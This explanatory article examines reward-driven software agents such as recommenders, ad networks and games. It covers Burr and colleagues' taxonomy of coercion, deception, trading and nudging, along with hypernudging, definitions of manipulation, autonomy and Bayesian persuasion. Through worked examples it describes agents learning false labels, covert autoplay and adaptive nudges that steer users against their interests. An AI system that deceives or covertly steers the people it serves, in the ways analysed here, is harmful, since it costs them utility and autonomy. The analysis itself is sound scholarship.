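# Software agents rewarded for what users do: steering, nudging and manipulation

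## Software agents whose reward depends on what users do

Much everyday software chooses what a person sees next and measures its success by how the person responds. Examples include recommender systems, advertising networks, many games, fitness trackers and some chatbots. The software adjusts its choices based on these responses, so over time it can become very good at producing them, whether or not the person benefits.

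A video site may have millions of titles, and a visitor has perhaps an hour, so a recommender system (software that chooses and orders the items a user sees from a larger catalogue) shows the visitor ten of them. It has some data about the visitor, such as the time of day, a rough location and what they watched last week. The visitor clicks on one of the ten or leaves without clicking. The site's owners have set the recommender to maximise its click-through rate, the share of displayed items that users click, so a click counts as a success. The recommender also uses the click to revise its estimates of what this visitor, and people with similar histories, will click on. It then chooses the next ten videos, and the cycle repeats.

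Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018) give a general account of this cycle in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*. All three worked at the University of Bristol, Burr and Cristianini in computer science and Ladyman in philosophy. AIhub's plain-language summary, *AI and human autonomy* (2020), places the work within ThinkBIG, a project that Cristianini led with European Research Council funding, and gives its guiding question as whether interacting with machines built to persuade us affects our autonomy. The 2018 paper's more modest stated aim was to provide a common vocabulary for the ethical, legal and psychological disputes about such software. People encountered it daily, often without realising it, and Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman saw confusion about even how to describe these interactions. They took no position on how much of this software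 there should be.

Burr and colleagues' central term is "intelligent software agent", meaning any program that can be described as having a model of its environment, and that uses the model to act towards its goals and updates it with information from the results. They adapted this from the definition of a "learning agent" in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. They then narrowed it to agents whose environment includes a human user and which reach their goals only if the user does certain things.

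Even a program with a table of click rates and a rule for updating it meets this definition, which doesn't require awareness or intent. "Autonomous" means only that the program itself makes the decision. The agent's actions can go beyond choosing which item to show. They can include setting the order of a list, its layout, the prices on it, and when it appears.

### The decision model

To describe how such an agent chooses, Burr and colleagues use the standard model of decision theory. The agent's environment is in some state, written $s_i$. The agent has a set of possible actions, $A$, with at least two members (otherwise there is nothing to decide), and it must choose one of them, $a$. Afterwards the environment will be in a new state, which could be any of $n$ possibilities $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_n$. The expected utility of the action is

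$$EU(a, s_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} P(s_j \mid a, s_i)\, U(a, s_j)$$

Here $P(s_j \mid a, s_i)$ is the probability that the environment ends up in state $s_j$, given that it was in $s_i$ and the agent did $a$. $U(a, s_j)$ is the number the agent assigns to that outcome. The sum multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The agent does this for every action and takes the one with the highest total:

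$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} EU(a, s_i)$$

The probabilities are the agent's beliefs, and the function $U$ is its goal. Changing the goal can change what the agent does even if its beliefs stay the same, as an invented example shows. Suppose the recommender has one slot to fill and estimates that a visitor would click on a documentary with probability 0.05 and on a short celebrity clip with probability 0.12. If a click is worth 1 and anything else 0, the expected utilities are 0.05 and 0.12, so the recommender picks the clip. Now suppose the owners decide to count minutes watched instead, and a visitor who clicks watches 20 minutes of the documentary or 3 minutes of the clip. With the same click probabilities, the expected utilities become 1.0 and 0.36, so the recommender picks the documentary.

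Burr and colleagues treat "utility", "reward" and "value" as interchangeable, since the disciplines they draw on use the words differently, but it is safer to separate reward from utility in what follows. Reward is the number the agent maximises, and utility is how good an outcome is for a particular party. The user has their own utility, which is not part of the agent's calculation unless somebody includes it.

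The social network X offers a working example of the model. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* describes the ranking code that X published in January 2026. For each candidate post, the system estimates the probability of 15 user actions, including liking, replying, sharing, watching a video, blocking the author and reporting the post. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results to get one score. In the model, the probabilities are the system's beliefs and the weights define its goal. If the system receives a reward equal to an action's weight whenever the user takes that action, the score is the expected reward from showing the post.

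Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian-language news report, says that X later added the weights' working values, on 13 August 2026, and that copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as a like. Each weight multiplies the probability that the user will take that action, so link-copying doesn't necessarily dominate the feed. If a user would like a given post with probability 0.04 and copy its link with probability 0.001 (made-up figures), the two actions contribute equally to its score. The weights also don't account for everything a user sees. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* notes that X held back the systems that use its language model, Grok, to predict whether a post breaks the rules.

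In the framework, the designer chooses the agent's utility function and keeps it fixed, while the agent's beliefs change with experience. In practice, the goal is fixed only from the program's side, since the company can change it. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, an analysis of the ranking formula Twitter used before it became X, platforms often adjust the weights in such formulas. A company that changes the weights in response to its own figures is running a second, slower feedback loop around the agent's.

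### Bounded rationality

Nobody can carry out the calculation in full. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, raised this objection to economics in his 1955 paper "A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice". The "economic man" of the textbooks had to attach a definite pay-off to every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently, and know what would follow from each choice, or at least how probable it was. Simon saw no evidence that people did this, or could, when facing choices of any complexity. He proposed replacing this "global rationality" with a kind that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have. McSweeney's *Introduction to A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* traces the name "bounded rationality" to 1957, when Simon gathered his papers into a book.

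Simon's example was a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. Offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. A threshold is then a sensible way to decide, and it needs far less information than a forecast of every future offer, although it ignores the difference between $16,000 and $25,000, which matters to the seller. Simon called this "satisficing". Econlib's *Herbert Alexander Simon* explains that getting information about the alternatives is costly and many consequences are unknowable, so people do as well as they think possible, partly by devising rules of thumb.

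The visitor to the video site is in the same position as the seller. People look at the top of the list, the pictures and what others have been watching, and stop when something seems good enough, instead of comparing a million titles. These rules of thumb, or heuristics, work well in some settings and can fail in others. For example, assuming that the first few results are probably the best is a good rule if the site orders the list by how well the items will suit the visitor, but a poor one if it orders them by how much each earns the site.

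Burr and colleagues apply the same idea to the software, which also has incomplete information, limited memory and limited time. It cannot calculate how every video would affect every viewer, so programmers let it learn shortcuts from results. The simplest method is the A/B test, which resembles a clinical trial. Some users get one version of a page, others get another, and the company keeps whichever did better. Google used this method to choose the colour of its web links from 41 shades of blue.

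A bandit algorithm does the same job continuously. Suppose an online shop has five possible designs for its front page and wants the one that sells most. The algorithm shows each design to some visitors and keeps a running estimate of sales per visitor. It shows the leading design more often to increase sales now, but still shows the others occasionally because the early leader may only have been lucky. Statisticians call this the trade-off between exploiting and exploring. Bandit algorithms are named after a puzzle about a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown odds.

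This procedure never determines why a design sells. Many learning methods estimate the reward for each action directly from a description of the situation, without separately modelling what happens in between. The formula's division into beliefs and goals is then an outside observer's way of interpreting the program, and the code has no two separate parts that match it. Burr and colleagues point out that testing or training can find a highly effective shortcut by chance and then exploit it. If the fifth front page sells more because it hurries people into buying, the algorithm will favour it, even though no designer intended this and nothing in the code refers to haste.

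Both parties are bounded, then, but the agent can learn from the pooled records of everyone who uses the service, while a visitor can learn only from their own past evenings.

### Feedback

In control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with making systems behave as intended, feedback is a signal from the controlled system back to the controller. The recommender gets feedback from the user, much as a thermostat gets it from a thermometer. It uses this signal to measure the effect of its last choice and to improve the estimates behind the next one.

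Some of this feedback is explicit. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* describes buttons marked "Show more" and "Show less", which temporarily raise or lower the ranking score of a post and of others like it. But asking people for feedback bothers them, and tracking their behaviour is easy, so most of these agents rely on engagement, meaning measured use of a service, such as clicks, shares or time spent. Users may not realise that an idle click has been recorded as a sign of what they like.

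A feedback loop forms when a system's output feeds back into its own input. In a positive feedback loop, a change gets larger on each pass. If a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, it picks up a faint hum, the speaker plays the hum back louder, and the microphone picks that up in turn, until a howl fills the room within a second or two. In a negative feedback loop, a change sets off something that cancels it. For example, a person who needs a train time looks it up on a search engine, and the answer removes the need that led to the search.

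"Positive" and "negative" here don't mean good and bad, or praise and complaint. Platforms use "negative feedback" differently, for a user's click on "not interested". Twitter's old formula gave a high weight to the predicted probability of such clicks, as the Knight First Amendment Institute noted with approval. Interaction with a recommender can produce either kind of feedback. Booking a holiday tends to end the visit, which is negative feedback. Watching one video may make the next more tempting, which is positive feedback. How many rounds of this could affect a person is a question about loops between two learners.

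### Clicks, purchases and exercise

The same scheme fits systems that look quite unlike each other. What varies is the action the agent needs from the user.

| System | The agent chooses | Its reward | The user may want | They part when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video or news recommender | items and their order | clicks | entertainment or information | a misleading title wins the click and wastes the visit |
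| Online shop | products, prices, layout | revenue | a good purchase at a fair price | a worse or dearer product earns the shop more |
| Mobile game | difficulty, timing of offers | playing time, purchases | a pleasant half-hour | the player stays longer than they meant to |
| Fitness tracker | what to suggest, and when | steps or workouts | better health | the user ought to rest |

Advertising networks fit the formula most closely. When a page loads, software chooses an advertisement in milliseconds by estimating how likely this user is to click on each one available and combining that with what the advertiser would pay for a click. In a hypothetical case, a bid of £2 with a 1 per cent chance of a click is worth 2p on average, while a bid of 50p with a 5 per cent chance is worth 2.5p, so the lower bid wins the space.

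None of these systems has to work against its user. Burr and colleagues attribute the popularity of recommenders largely to the fact that they serve both sides, since users get a shortlist from a catalogue they could never examine in full and the site gets clicks. The interaction is cooperative where the two sides' utility functions agree, and partly competitive to the degree that they differ. Burr and colleagues object that technical writing often treats "maximising relevance for the user" and "maximising the click-through rate" as the same goal. Search engines show how much the choice of measure matters. A user who finds the link and leaves a search engine is a success, and one who lingers is a sign of poor results, whereas social networks do not seem to aim for short visits.

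### What the framework claims

Besides decision theory and Simon's work, the framework draws on three main sources. B. J. Fogg's work on "persuasive technology" in the early 2000s established the study of computers designed to change what people think and do. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's book *Nudge* (2008) showed how the way a choice is presented affects what people choose, even when every option stays open and the financial incentives barely change. Control theory contributed the idea of one system steering another, but the effects of a textbook controller's actions are known, whereas a software agent has to estimate how a person will respond and will sometimes be wrong. Burr and colleagues used these sources to classify the means of influence as coercion, deception, trading and nudging. They also made three empirical claims, with very different degrees of confidence.

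They were surest that agents can steer people, that is, raise the probability that users do what the agent is rewarded for. Many clicks on a feed may show only that the agent predicted well what people were going to do anyway, so testing for steering requires comparing its users with similar people who saw a different selection, or none.

They were more tentative about what the agents learn, raising the possibility that it is what users "cannot resist" rather than what users want. A click shows that an item was attractive enough to click on, but not why. More clicks will not settle the question, because people who want an item and people who merely fail to resist it can leave identical records. The evidence has to include some other measure of what people want, such as what they say afterwards or what they choose when they have time to think.

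The third claim is that long interaction may change the user. People learn too, and someone who spends years with an agent's selections may come away with different beliefs about the world or different desires. In the framework, these are second-order effects, and they can arise without anyone intending them. The authors wrote in 2018 that there was not enough evidence to decide on behavioural addiction, one of their two main examples. This third claim is also the hardest to test, because the change has to outlast the session and researchers have to rule out that the user was already changing in that direction and the agent merely followed.

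## The four kinds of influence: coercion, deception, trading and nudging

A person making a choice has a set of options, an opinion of what each is worth, and a way of deciding based on those opinions. The options' real worth may be different, and the person may learn it only afterwards. Burr and colleagues sort an agent's means of influence by which of these it acts on. Coercion changes the set of options, and deception changes what an option seems to be worth. Trading offers the user something that really is worth more. Nudging works on the user's rules of thumb. Burr and colleagues group trading and nudging as "persuasion", following Fogg, who used that word for influence without coercion or deception.

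Classifying an action this way requires knowing only what changed for the user, not what the agent intended. This makes the method easier to apply to software, whose intentions are hard to establish and may not exist.

### One choice, four ways to change it

Suppose a visitor to a news site can read article A, watch video B or leave. In this invented example, article A is worth 6 to the visitor and earns the agent a reward of 1. Video B is worth 2 to the visitor and 5 to the agent, and leaving is worth 0 to both. The visitor's values and the agent's rewards are on different scales, so they can't be meaningfully added. A visitor who knows what each option is worth to them reads A. The agent would earn 4 more if the visitor watched B, and it has four ways to make that happen.

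| Kind of influence | What the agent does | What the visitor does | Worth to the user | Reward to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | shows A and B as they are | reads A | 6 | 1 |
| Coercion | removes A | watches B, because 2 beats 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Deception | labels B as though it were worth 8 | watches B, expecting 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Trading | adds a benefit worth 5 to B, at a cost of 1 to itself | watches B, because 7 beats 6 | 7 | 4 |
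| Nudging | plays B automatically | watches B 70% of the time, otherwise reads A | 3.2 | 3.8 |

The nudging figures are averages. The user gets $0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 6 = 3.2$ and the agent gets $0.7 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 1 = 3.8$.

Coercion and deception give both parties the same payoffs in different ways. A coerced visitor knows what B is worth and correctly picks the best remaining option, while a deceived visitor still has every option but picks the wrong one by reasoning well from a false premise. Coercion also works only if the visitor prefers B to leaving. If B were worth −1 to them, they would leave once A was removed, and the agent would earn nothing. A false label would work even for a worthless video, at least until the visitor learned to distrust labels.

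Trading is the only one of the four that leaves both sides better off than if the agent had done nothing. The visitor prefers B to A only if B comes with an extra benefit worth more than 4, and the agent still gains if it gives up less than 4 to provide that benefit. A trade is possible because the agent can provide something worth 5 to the visitor by giving up only 1.

The agent still earns less from trading than from coercion or deception. If it maximises reward over a single visit and all four methods are available, it will remove A or lie about B. It will trade only if something rules those methods out or makes them less rewarding than trading. Nudging earns the least in the table, but only slightly less than trading. If autoplay works with probability $p$, the agent's average reward from nudging is $1 + 4p$, which exceeds the 4 it gets from trading when $p$ is above 0.75.

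### What the four look like in real software

Burr and colleagues' example of coercion, which they call mild, is a promotional video that users can't skip to get to what they came for. Their main example of deception is clickbait, which misrepresents what a link leads to. Pop-ups that warn of a non-existent virus are also deceptive.

A discount is the clearest example of a trade, since it makes the purchase worth more to the buyer. A useful recommendation is also a trade, because it makes an item easier to find, even though the item itself doesn't change. To make such offers, the agent needs some estimate of the user's utility. A hotel site can ask users whether location or price matters more, and the designers of a price-comparison site can assume that everyone wants the cheapest deal. Most recommenders infer utility from behaviour. In "collaborative filtering", the software finds users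 who liked the same items and recommends to each what the others liked, without needing information about the items' content. "Content-based filtering" recommends items similar to those the user has already chosen.

A trading agent models the user's utility without adopting it as its own goal. The user's benefit is a means of earning reward, so the agent has no incentive to keep providing it once something else earns more reward. Burr and colleagues see a possible conflict when a site has to choose between recommending a free video and one the user must pay for.

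Nudges include pre-selected options, the order of a list, reminders, the wording of a choice, and messages about what other people do. *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems* (Jesse and Jannach, 2020) lists 87 such mechanisms from the research literature and reports that researchers had tried only a small share of them in recommenders. Jesse and Jannach add that a plain list of recommendations is already a nudge, because it makes some options easier to see than others. Some nudges adapt to the person. For example, game developers can monitor players' attention and adjust the game just before a player loses interest and quits.

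One screen can combine several kinds of influence. A shop that puts a discounted jacket at the top of the page is both trading and nudging. If it adds a countdown clock but the discount won't end when the clock runs out, it is also deceiving customers.

### Cases that are hard to classify

Many services demand personal data in return for access. Suppose the site lets the visitor read A only after they hand over their browsing history, and the visitor's dislike of this lowers the value of A by 3. A is now worth 3, which is still more than B, so the visitor agrees. Burr and colleagues list such demands under coercion because the site has attached a condition to one of the options. But a price is also a condition, and charging for a newspaper isn't coercion, so exchanging an article for data could also be a trade.

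Burr and colleagues accept that such cases may not be straightforward, and cite an antitrust case against Facebook in Germany. One question in that case was whether the company was using people's fear of social isolation to extort their agreement, or only setting terms that they were free to reject. The answer seems to depend on what leaving is worth to the user. A visitor who loses nothing by leaving can refuse bad terms, but if everyone they know is on the site and leaving is worth −10, they will accept almost any terms.

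Other writers use "coercion" more narrowly. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, cite a definition in which coercion leaves a person only one acceptable choice. Jacobs (2019), in *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people*, reserves the word for influence that leaves no choice at all, and notes that ethicists consider it almost always impermissible. An unskippable advertisement fits neither definition if the viewer can close the page, so the usual moral judgment of coercion doesn't extend to everything Burr and colleagues call coercion.

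A true but emotive headline falls between deception and nudging. Suppose the site advertises B with an accurate headline about a family losing their home. Burr and colleagues count the use of emotional associations as nudging, because the agent hasn't misrepresented the option. Yet the visitor may expect something worth 8 and get something worth 2, as happened with the false label. True statements can mislead, as Carroll and colleagues show with the example of someone who keeps a traveller off a flight by talking about real, recent plane crashes.

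One way to tell deception from nudging is to imagine a visitor with unlimited time and attention. Autoplay is a nudge, because this visitor would stop the video and read A. The false label would still mislead them, since nothing on the page contradicts it, so it is deception. The headline is deceptive if it would give even this visitor the wrong idea of what B contains, and a nudge if it only draws in people who are in a hurry. An agent that has learned only that such headlines raise clicks has no information about whether it is deceiving or nudging.

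Removing an option can also be hard to distinguish from burying it. A recommender that puts A on the fortieth page of results is nudging, and one that deletes A is coercing, but a user who looks at only the first ten items will miss A either way. Jesse and Jannach note that some recommenders filter out options entirely, which violates the usual condition that a nudge leaves people free to choose. Carroll and colleagues go further and suggest that a search engine that hides results to serve its own objectives could be said to hold coercive power over a user who relies on it.

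### Nudges that help and nudges that harm

Now suppose that visitors watch B 70% of the time out of habit, and the site starts autoplaying A, so that they watch A 70% of the time instead. The user's average rises from 3.2 to 4.8 and the agent's falls from 3.8 to 2.2. The mechanism is the same as when the site autoplayed B, and Burr and colleagues call both nudges. In their framework, a nudge may raise or lower the user's utility.

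Thaler and Sunstein's definition, quoted in *Finding the 'nudge' in hypernudge* (Mills, 2022), says a nudge leaves every option open, keeps incentives largely unchanged and "must be easy and cheap to avoid". The definition doesn't require a nudge to do any good, but the principle they paired with it, "libertarian paternalism", holds that nudges should help people decide better than they otherwise would. Jesse and Jannach conclude that nudging, in the original sense, is always for the person's benefit. On a strict reading, an airline website that steers customers into buying extras they don't need would therefore not be nudging.

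The wider usage is better suited to agents that learn from reward. An agent that learns only from its own reward would drop the default to A as soon as it had tried both, since 2.2 is less than 3.8. A helpful default lasts if the agent's reward rises with the user's utility, or if a designer sets the default and prevents the agent from changing it.

### Hypernudging

The classic nudge is fixed, such as fruit placed in front of the cake in a cafeteria. The legal scholar Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, argues that data-driven nudges deserve their own name because they keep changing. Yeung compares a speed hump with Google Maps. The hump slows down every vehicle, including ambulances. Google Maps suggests a route to one particular driver, and if the driver ignores it, works out a new suggestion from the car's position and the current traffic.

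Such a system updates in three ways at once. The software adjusts a person's choices in response to their behaviour. It sends data back to the designer, who can store it and use it for other purposes. It also adjusts everyone's choices as trends appear across the population. Yeung adds that a speed hump affects one or two vehicles at a time, whereas a single change by Facebook can affect millions of people at once, and finds Facebook's power considerably more troubling for that reason.

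The worked example shows how much the agent can gain by adapting. Suppose the 70% success rate of autoplay is an average of 95% in the evening and 45% at lunchtime, with equal numbers of visits at each. The agent discovers that showing that a friend has watched B works better at lunchtime, succeeding 75% of the time. It then uses autoplay in the evening and the friend's viewing at lunchtime, which raises the overall success rate to 85%. The agent's average reward rises to 4.4, more than it would earn by trading, and the user's average falls to 2.6. The gain comes entirely from using each nudge when it works best, since neither has become stronger.

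Mills, an economist, thinks Yeung's term "hypernudge" needs a more precise definition. He defines it as a system of nudges that changes over time in response to feedback, rather than a special type of nudge. Personalisation alone isn't enough. In one American project, students applying for financial aid got text messages that depended on how much of the form they had completed. A short computer script was enough to do this. Mills doesn't count these messages as hypernudging, because they changed only at set intervals and responded to only one thing. By his definition, an adaptive recommender is a fairly clear case of hypernudging.

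Mills also doubts that the speed hump is a nudge, since ignoring it can damage the car. Cases like this fit awkwardly into Burr and colleagues' taxonomy. Trading covers making the agent's preferred option better, but an agent can also make the other options worse. Carroll and colleagues mention subscriptions that are quick to start but much harder to cancel. The nearest category is coercion, since the company has put conditions on leaving, although users can still leave.

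A nudge must be easy to avoid, but a series of nudges may not be, even if each one is. Stopping one video takes a second, but if the software responds to each refusal by trying something else, the user has to keep refusing all evening.

### What counts as manipulation

Whether any of the agent's actions counts as manipulation, which is not one of the four categories, depends on the definition. The most influential definition, from the philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, is "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making" (quoted by Jacobs). A longer version, quoted by Carroll and colleagues, adds that the influence is intentional and exploits the person's weaknesses as a decision-maker. Hiddenness matters because people can't consent to an influence they don't know about, and may fail to resist it.

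The false label is manipulation on this account, and the openly advertised benefit is not. Whether removing A counts as manipulation depends on whether the visitor ever learns that A existed. Autoplay is harder to classify, because the visitor sees the video start but doesn't see that the site has tested which videos people fail to stop, or that it earns five times as much from this one. Carroll and colleagues point out that people may not know how a system decides, how it was trained, or even that it is operating, and that it's unclear which kind of ignorance should count. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of manipulative chatbots, gives one answer by defining AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. Autoplay would qualify if visitors don't know what the site is trying to maximise.

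Some manipulation isn't hidden. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, give the example of the guilt trip. A person can know that a relative is trying to make them feel guilty and still give in. Franklin and colleagues accept that manipulation is usually covert, but they don't think covertness can define it. The guilt trip is also a problem for Carroll and colleagues, who suggest that people who know they are being influenced are either persuaded, if they assent, or coerced, if they don't. Someone who gives in to a guilt trip may not assent but still has other options, so they may fit neither category.

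The philosopher Michael Klenk avoids this problem by making carelessness the mark of manipulation. A manipulator wants a certain result and doesn't care whether the method gives the other person a good reason to go along with it. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar view, held by the philosopher Marcia Baron, on which a manipulator need only have an aim and be reckless about how to achieve it. On Klenk's account, the guilt trip counts as manipulation, and so does autoplay, because a video starting by itself is no reason to watch it. But an agent rewarded for clicks is always careless in this sense, since it offers a real benefit or a false label depending on which gets more clicks. Taken strictly, the account may make even the agent's honest offers manipulative, which seems too broad. A defender could reply that honest offers from an agent built to maximise clicks are in fact manipulative.

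Carroll and colleagues describe four axes along which definitions of manipulation differ: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They ask how anyone could measure each one in software, but don't settle on a definition themselves.

An agent has an incentive to influence a person if changing the person's behaviour or state of mind would increase the agent's reward in training. Researchers can look for such an incentive by drawing a diagram of causes and effects and checking whether any path runs from the agent's action, through the person, to the reward. In the example, all four methods have such a path, since each gets the visitor to watch B. An agent with an incentive may still not act on it, because it may have too little data or may never have tried the action.

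To judge intent, Carroll and colleagues ask whether the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Under a formal test by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, roughly, an agent intended an action if it had alternatives and none had a higher expected utility according to its own model. An agent that autoplays B because it estimates 3.8 for autoplay and 1 for doing nothing passes this test. A bandit algorithm that tries autoplay at random to learn its effect doesn't, although the visitor loses just as much. The test also requires access to the agent's model, and many learning systems have no separate model to inspect. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests alternatives, such as considering the designers' intentions, or dropping intent and asking whether the harm was foreseeable.

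Harm is how much worse off an action leaves a person than they would have been without it. If the baseline is the 6 the visitor gets when this site behaves well, removing A or mislabelling B leaves them 4 worse off, autoplay 2.8 worse off on average, and the trade 1 better off. But without any recommender, they might have found neither A nor B and ended up with 0. Against that baseline, all four actions leave them better off. Carroll and colleagues raise this difficulty for real recommenders, where the alternative could be a random list, a chronological one, a competitor's product or no platform at all. Choosing among these baselines is partly a value judgement.

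| What the agent does | Hidden influence | Carelessness about reasons | Incentive, covertness and harm (against 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes A | manipulation only if the visitor doesn't know about A | probably not, since B really is the best option left | incentive; covert if unannounced; loss of 4 |
| Labels B as worth 8 | manipulation | manipulation | incentive; covert; loss of 4 |
| Adds a benefit to B | not manipulation if the terms are open | not on a lenient reading, since the benefit is a real reason | incentive; open; gain of 1 |
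| Autoplays B | disputed, since the video is visible and its purpose isn't | manipulation | incentive; partly covert; average loss of 2.8 |

The table leaves out intent because intent depends on how the agent came to choose the action, which can't be determined from the payoffs. The definitions agree about the false label and mostly agree about the trade. They disagree about autoplay, which is a problem because recommenders use defaults and rankings all the time.

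Calling something manipulation also doesn't settle how bad it is. Jacobs holds that manipulation is always ethically impermissible, but Zard (2024), in *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising*, separates the question of whether targeted advertising manipulates people from the question of how wrong that would be. With this separation, people can agree that autoplay is manipulative and still disagree about how wrong it is.

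### Autonomy

People usually think it matters because of autonomy, the ability to govern one's own conduct. Burr and colleagues contrast two families of accounts of autonomy. One looks at what happens in a person's mind when they choose. Harry Frankfurt's well-known version relies on higher-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. A visitor may want to watch B and also wish they didn't want to. If they watch it anyway, they act on a desire that conflicts with the one they hold on reflection, so they fall short of autonomy. Nudges tend to work before reflection starts, so they can easily produce this conflict. But if the visitor would on reflection be happy to watch B, autoplay causes no conflict, and Frankfurt's condition gives no reason to object.

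It gives no reason to object to the removal of A either, because the visitor considers what is on offer, chooses B and has no regrets. Relational accounts deal better with this case because they consider a person's real opportunities and their social and material circumstances. *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* (Laitinen and Sahlgren, 2021) combines the two approaches. It describes autonomy as involving the capacity to decide for oneself, the use of that capacity, respect from others, self-respect, and resources such as information and money.

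Jacobs gives an example where the two approaches lead to different conclusions. Miriam, an imaginary 88-year-old living alone, uses a pill bottle whose cap lights up when her medicine is due. She wants to take her medicine, so the light serves a desire that she endorses. The bottle can also send reports to her family and carers if she agrees. Because she depends on them, she may find it hard to refuse, and they might use the reports to decide that she should move to a nursing home. Miriam's desires fit together well, but the device may still leave her with less control over her life.

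The stakes also matter. Laitinen and Sahlgren borrow an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor, for whom restricting someone's religion is serious, while making them stop at a red light barely limits their autonomy. Watching one unwanted video is much closer to stopping at the light. *Manipulation and the AI Act* responds that the losses add up. An evening of scrolling may only mean that the laundry doesn't get done, but over a lifetime, scrolling can take up years.

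Burr and colleagues separate autonomy from utility and ask about all four combinations:

- A nudge can promote autonomy and raise utility, as when an accurate summary of A and B helps the visitor to choose A.
- It can restrict autonomy and raise utility, as when the site opens A by default.
- It can promote autonomy and lower utility. A visitor encouraged to ignore the recommendations and browse the full catalogue might find A only after a search that cost them 4, and end up with 2.
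- It can restrict autonomy and lower utility, as autoplaying B does.

Burr and colleagues illustrate the last combination with "a coercive or deceptive nudge", which their taxonomy rules out because it defines nudging as involving neither coercion nor deception. Autoplay shows that the combination is possible without either.

In *The Ethics of Influence* (2016), Sunstein defends nudging by arguing that some nudges promote autonomy by making sure choices are informed, and that others help people who would rather not choose. The philosopher Neil Levy defends "nudges to reason", which prompt people to think. An example would be a message that stops someone who is about to share an upsetting news story and asks whether they trust it. Burr and colleagues accept that such nudges can support autonomy but don't extend this to defaults, which take users out of the decision and assume they want the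 default. Some critics reject even nudges to reason because they think these still fail to treat people as capable of deliberating for themselves.

Sunstein also argued that nudging is inevitable, because every choice has to be presented somehow. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, disputes this. An employer can enrol staff in a pension by default or leave them out by default, but it can also require everyone to answer a neutrally worded question, which needn't nudge them at all. Wording also affects choices less often than popular books suggest, and some of its effects weaken with experience. Koralus compares the argument to saying that urban planning is inevitable because people live in cities, even though many old cities grew without a plan.

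For recommenders, Sunstein seems right that some influence is unavoidable, since a list has to have a first item. But that item doesn't have to be the one that earns the agent most. A site could order its list by date, or let the user pick the order. Sunstein's defence was also mainly about governments, and he excluded nudges with illicit ends, such as helping powerful private groups. So his defence gives little support to an agent that autoplays B because B pays five times as much. Koralus's larger worry is that if AI systems frame most of people's choices, they could shape what a whole society thinks without anyone noticing, even if each nudge is mild and well meant.

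### Whether the agent is a moral agent

Researchers disagree about who should answer for an agent that restricts someone's autonomy. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that software can itself be a moral agent if it interacts with its environment, changes its state by itself, adapts its own rules, and can do good or harm. They held that such software is accountable but not responsible, so people may modify or delete it but it doesn't deserve punishment. Burr and colleagues accept that their agents meet these conditions but take no position on whether this makes them moral agents. They note that many animals would meet the conditions too, and that people don't normally regard animals as moral agents. Laitinen and Sahlgren reject Floridi and Sanders's conclusion. In their view AI systems have no duties, but norms about how such systems ought to be give duties to the people who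 design and use them. Both this view and Floridi and Sanders's allow someone to switch off the autoplay in the news-site example, but Laitinen and Sahlgren's has the practical advantage of keeping attention afterwards on the people who chose the agent's reward. Burr and colleagues raise the possibility that a society could decide to hold the software accountable and take no measures against the company that runs it.

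## The agent and the user as players in a game

The best choice for a site that earns money from clicks depends on what its visitors do, and the best choice for a visitor depends on how the site picks its recommendations. Game theory is the study of such situations. Burr and colleagues borrow its vocabulary of cooperation and competition, but they don't set up or solve a game. Their formula has a single decision-maker, the agent, and represents the user, as it might the weather, only as a set of probabilities.

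A user modelled as a player can work out what the agent is doing and respond to it. How much this helps depends on how well the user reasons and on which side can commit to a policy before the other moves.

### A rational user who knows the policy

In 2011, the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published a model called "Bayesian persuasion", in which one side controls what the other learns. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) describes it in three steps. A sender and a receiver start with the same beliefs about an uncertain fact. Before learning the fact, the sender commits to a rule for what to reveal in each case. The receiver, who knows the rule, sees the resulting signal, revises their beliefs by Bayes' rule (the formula for updating a probability on new evidence) and does whatever is best for them given those beliefs. *Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited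 Communication* (2020) applies the model to a retailer recommending products to a customer, where the rule is the recommendation system.

Suppose an item has a 30% chance of suiting the user. The user gains 1 from clicking on a suitable item and loses 1 from clicking on an unsuitable one, so they click if the item is at least 50% likely to suit them. The agent can tell which items are suitable and earns 1 for every click. Without recommendations, the user would never click, because 30% is less than 50%.

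If the agent is fully honest, it recommends every suitable item and nothing else. The user clicks on 30% of items and gains 0.3 per item on average. But the agent can also recommend a fraction $q$ of the unsuitable items. The probability that a recommended item is suitable is then

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7q}$$

This stays at 0.5 or above as long as $q$ is at most 3/7. At $q = 3/7$, the agent recommends $0.3 + 0.7 \times 3/7 = 0.6$ of all items, and the user clicks on every recommended item. Clicks have doubled from 30% to 60% of items, but half of them are now mistakes, so the user's expected gain is $0.3 - 0.3 = 0$, the same as with no recommender.

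The user knows that half the recommendations are bad but has no better response, since ignoring them all would also give a payoff of 0. So an agent can steer even a perfectly rational user who knows its policy, as long as it has information the user lacks and controls how much of it the user gets.

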